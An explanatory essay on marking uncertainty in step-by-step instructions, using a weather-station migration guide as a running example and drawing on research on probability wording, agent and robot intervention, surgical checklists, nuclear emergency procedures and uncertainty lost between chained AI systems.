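A check can contain the same mistake as the step it is meant to verify. If a model's instructions are based on the wrong assumption that all the readings are in one folder, the check may be to confirm that one folder was copied, and an incomplete copy will pass. It is safer to check for the result the user wants, such as a file for every month, than for a detail of the writer's method, such as a folder with a certain name.

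Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, compared two ways of pointing out doubtful statements in long factual answers. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 had to verify five statements of their choice in each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed specific doubts in order of priority, each with a reason and a suggested way to check it.

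| Result | Label on every sentence | Ranked doubts with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in correct judgements could be due to chance, but people clearly wasted fewer checks with the ranked list. The experiment can't show which feature helped, because U-Lens also marked smaller pieces of text and put them in order. Nobody had to carry out any instructions, so the result applies to procedures only by analogy.

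### Words or numbers

A writer can express a probability as a phrase such as "unlikely" or a number such as 5%. Earlier research summarised in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that people find words more natural, but that numbers are less ambiguous and more precise.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, which found that people broadly agree on what most of 52 probability expressions mean. The notable exception was "possible". Negatively worded expressions produce less precise estimates than positively worded ones.

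The meaning of a phrase such as "a small chance" also depends on context. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is a common one. Severe consequences have the same effect, even when the events are equally common. Suppose a guide warns of "a small chance" that the screen will stay blank for a minute and "a small chance" that the old readings will be lost. Readers would probably think the loss more likely, even if the writer meant 1% both times. That might make them usefully careful, but the writer can't convey 1% with those words.

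The main problem with stating confidence in a procedure in words is that they are too coarse. Five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", have consistent enough meanings to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work. But in a good guide, nearly every step would count as "very likely" to be right, whether its error rate was 0.1% or 5%. A twenty-step guide nearly always works if each step has a 0.1% error rate, but usually fails if each has a 5% error rate.

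Models can learn to express their confidence in either form about equally well, so the choice can depend on what readers need. The most informative number describes a track record, for example "Of 100 guides like this one, 67 worked without changes on a new computer." This wording also makes clear what counts as working. A hundred guides are too few to measure the rate precisely, so the writer should be no more exact than "about two in three."

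### Why probability alone doesn't decide where to warn

If a guide has room for only one or two warnings, the writer needs to consider both how likely each step is to be wrong and how much the user gains by stopping there. Placing warnings based only on the likelihood of error can put them at the wrong steps.

The intervention advantage is the expected gain from intervening at some point instead of continuing. Lin and colleagues define it as

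E[U | intervene] − E[U | continue]

where U is the value of the eventual result and E means the average over everything that might happen. For a simple check, this comes to

q × d × L − c

Here q is the chance that something is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals it in time, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose the weather-station guide has a 5% chance of naming the wrong time-zone setting. If it does, the user will eventually notice that the clock is wrong and lose ten minutes. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the user fails to copy some of the old readings before the step that erases the memory card. The owner would gladly work 40 hours to get those readings back.

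| | Time-zone setting | Erasing the card |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that something is wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that the check reveals it | 90% | 90% |
| Loss avoided by catching it | 10 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Cost of the check | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Intervention advantage | −1.55 minutes | +19.6 minutes |
| Doubt at which the check breaks even | 22% | 0.09% |

The time-zone setting is five times as likely to be wrong, yet checking it wastes time on average. Checking the copy before erasing the card is worthwhile if the doubt is above about one in a thousand. The writer therefore doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 3%, which helps because models estimate such figures badly. The check has to come before the erasure, because afterwards d is zero and the check takes two minutes with no benefit.

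Probability still helps in choosing between responses. Suppose copying the entire card takes ten minutes and removes all the risk. At 1% doubt, copying saves a net 14 minutes on average, which is less than the quick check saves. Above about 3.3% doubt, copying saves more.

#### Evidence from agents and robots

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this difference with AI agents in the simulated household ALFWorld. They replayed runs to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Handing over carried a penalty, so it was worthwhile only if the expert could still save the task. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so a high predicted risk was not enough to choose between them.

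A standard correction reduced the calibration error of the agents' confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but it didn't improve choices based on that confidence, because it left the cases ranked in the same order. Training the predictor to estimate the value of handing over, instead of the chance of failure, reduced the average loss compared with the best action from 0.51 to 0.09.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of intervening handed 35% of the tasks to the helper, GPT-5.4, and succeeded at 45%. A controller that reacted to failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded at 37%. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning questions, so it depends on how much the available help can achieve.

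False alarms matter more when the response is expensive. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied alarms for simulated robots, where the response was to stop and start the task again. If a share p of runs fail, acting on the alarms pays only while the false-alarm rate is below

(p/(1 − p)) × (S/C)

where S is the average saving per failed run and C is the cost of needlessly stopping a good one. If 10% of runs fail and S is a fifth of C, the limit is 2.2%. In the main experiments, even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at once could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. None of the real monitors did better than never intervening, although most looked acceptable on the usual measures of detection and timing.

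When a check takes only a glance at a screen, a false alarm wastes very little effort, so a guide can include the check even if most alarms would be false. Starting again takes much more effort, so the guide shouldn't tell users to do so at every sign of trouble.

A warning is more useful if it comes with a remedy. In one set of 66 failed robot runs, 14 included a point from which continuing gave at least an even chance of success. That number rose to 34 when the robot could either continue or make a scripted recovery move. In other settings the recovery move made success less likely, so the instructions for what to do when a check fails need testing too.

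### Pause points in surgery

Surgical teams use a checklist with checks before important transitions, and nobody has to estimate the chance of an error. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) lists the three pauses in the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist as sign-in, time-out and sign-out. They come before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. If the team has the wrong patient, discovering this before the first cut wastes a few minutes, while discovering it afterwards is far more serious.

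*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported the first results from a 19-item checklist introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), found no significant fall in deaths or complications after 101 hospitals adopted checklists. It compared the three months before adoption with the three months after. NEJM Journal Watch reports that each period included more than 100,000 procedures and that mortality was 0.71% before adoption. With those numbers, the study would easily have detected deaths falling by half, as they nearly did in the earlier study, but it could have missed a fall of a tenth.

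Both studies compared outcomes before and after the change, so anything else that changed at the same time could have hidden or exaggerated the effect. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. Staff may also have completed the form without really pausing. In an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the hospitals' own reports of nearly complete use.

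Later reviews haven't settled the question. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses that all linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated overall confidence in the results as critically low.

The evidence therefore supports pause points less firmly than their popularity suggests. If Leape is right, the wording of a check matters as well as its position. Users can easily tick "make sure your readings are safe" without doing anything. An instruction to open the oldest file and read its date at least gives them something definite to do.

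### Expected results in nuclear procedures

Nuclear power stations combine checks with instructions for what to do when a check fails. Nebraska Public Power District's *Guideline for Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1984), written for the Cooper Nuclear Station, uses two columns. The left gives the operator's actions and the expected indications, and the right explains what to do if those indications don't appear.

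The guideline requires a contingency action for each case where the expected result might not occur. Each contingency must end with an instruction on where to go next in the procedure. Otherwise, an operator who has fixed a problem may not know whether to repeat the step or move on. Writers must put a caution immediately before the step it applies to, on the same page, and may not use it in place of an instruction.

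Writers should give limits as numbers where possible and include the system's response time where it helps. "The start page should appear within five minutes" is more useful than "the start page should appear" because it tells the user when to suspect a fault. A stated response time would have helped GitLab's engineers, who mistook a program's normal silent wait for a fault.

Writers don't have to give expected results for routine tasks, which keeps important checks from getting lost among trivial ones. The guideline is evidence of how an industry writes critical procedures, but it includes no measurements of whether operators make fewer mistakes with this format.

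### The same instructions written three ways

The following example is a corrected part of the weather-station guide, in which the user copies the old readings before erasing the card. Without any statement of uncertainty, the instructions might read:

1. Shut down the old computer and put its memory card in your laptop.
2. Copy the "readings" folder from the card to the laptop.
3. Erase the card and write the new system to it.
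4. Put the card in the new computer, switch it on and choose your time zone.
5. Copy the "readings" folder to the new computer.

With a hedge on every step, they become:

1. Shut down the old computer, if possible, and put its memory card in your laptop.
2. Copy the folder, which is probably called "readings", from the card to the laptop.
3. Erase the card and write the new system to it, although this may not work in every case.
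4. Put the card in the new computer, which should start, and choose what is likely to be your time zone.
5. Copy the "readings" folder to the new computer, which will probably restore your data.

With targeted checks, they become:

1. Shut down the old computer and put its memory card in your laptop.
2. Copy the "readings" folder from the card to the laptop. Some versions of the software keep older readings in a second folder called "archive". Open the copy on your laptop and look for your first month of readings. If it is missing, copy the "archive" folder too and look again. Don't continue until you have found it.
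3. Erase the card and write the new system to it. You can't undo this.
4. Put the card in the new computer, switch it on and choose your time zone.
5. Copy everything you saved to the new computer. Keep the copy on your laptop until the new computer's chart shows your first month.

Suppose 1,000 people follow the instructions, and ten of them have older readings in the second folder. With the first version, all ten lose those readings. If the check works for 90% of them, one person loses readings with the third version. The check takes the group about 33 hours in total and spares nine people a loss that each values at 40 hours, or 360 hours altogether.

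The hedged version would probably do little better than the first. Readers who take the hedges seriously have five doubts and no way to resolve them. The hedge in step 2 also draws their attention to the folder's name, which is correct, and away from the missing files.

The targeted version doesn't warn about the time zone, even though that setting is more likely to be wrong, because the user will see the mistake on the clock and can fix it. Nobody has tested these three versions with users, so the 90% is an assumption. The targeted version is also much longer, and adding checks to every step would again produce too many warnings.

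### Objections to marking only some steps

People may stop noticing warnings they see often. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users still accept wrong answers despite standing warnings on the major chatbots. Some U-Lens participants complained that the labels on every sentence marked too much text and left them to decide where to start. General warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes an experiment in which a warning that misinformation is everywhere lowered belief in accurate headlines. A hedge on every step could similarly lead someone to change a step that was right.

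Marking fewer steps has the opposite risk, because readers may assume that the rest are safe. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, cites research showing that people trust unlabelled content more when other content has warning labels, because they assume that someone has checked it. A participant testing the text-highlighting tool in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) raised the same concern, and one U-Lens participant said they read the unmarked text less carefully. But findings on labels for individual items conflict, and most of this research is about news and images.

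Checking a result reduces this risk because it also tests the unmarked steps that led to it. If the user can't find the first month of readings, something has gone wrong, whether because of the text, an unusual version of the software or the user's mistake. The writer can also explain what a missing check means, for example, "Steps without a check can still go wrong, but you will notice and can undo the mistake." The writer has to make sure this is true.

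Many users would rather have a single answer than a set of checks, which is reasonable before they start, when they have only one decision to make. A short statement at the top of the guide can give them that answer: "About two in three guides like this work the first time. If you do the check in step 2, you are very unlikely to lose your readings." This covers both the chance of failure and the worst likely consequence. It can't replace the checks, because a user halfway through needs to know whether their own copy of the readings is complete.

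### Confidence that disappears between systems

A warning can also disappear before it reaches the user, for example when one program chooses a method, a second writes the instructions, and a third shortens them for a phone screen. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "confidence laundering" to mean passing an uncertain decision to the next system in a form that makes it look reliable.

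In one paper's example, an agent choosing between three search queries assigns them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case, and 36%, 34% and 30% in another. It sends the first query both times, so the next system can't distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. Similarly, if the weather-station guide names one folder, the reader can't tell whether the model was sure of the name or nearly chose another.

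The next system can assess the query itself, but that won't recover the alternatives the first one considered. A confidence score helps only partly. A score of 36% shows doubt, but not whether the doubt is about the question, the evidence or the choice of tool, and each calls for a different response.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of passing on uncertainty with the small model Qwen-1.5B. The model searched the web and answered each question 20 times. They treated it as uncertain if its answers had many different meanings. They tried to predict this uncertainty from the final answer alone and from the answer combined with a score, a written description of the doubt, or information about the model's internal activity. Adding the internal activity gave the best predictions.

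That result has limited use for written guides. People can't read a model's internal activity, and only compatible systems can use it. The test also measured whether someone could recover the model's uncertainty, not whether its answer was wrong.

In text that people will read, an uncertain step should include the reason for the doubt and the check that resolves it. A percentage in a side panel is lost when somebody pastes the guide into an email, but a check written into the step, such as "look for your first month of readings", is copied with it. If a writer gives a probability, a number is safer than a word, both between people and between models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that a model's interpretation of a probability word shifts with its prior belief about the statement.

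A program that shortens instructions might still remove a check because it looks like an optional explanation. Developers can reduce that risk by storing each step as a record with separate fields for the action, the expected result and what to do if the result differs, and by rejecting any shortened version that omits a field. The Cooper guideline protects against a similar loss on paper by requiring each caution to be on the same page as its step.
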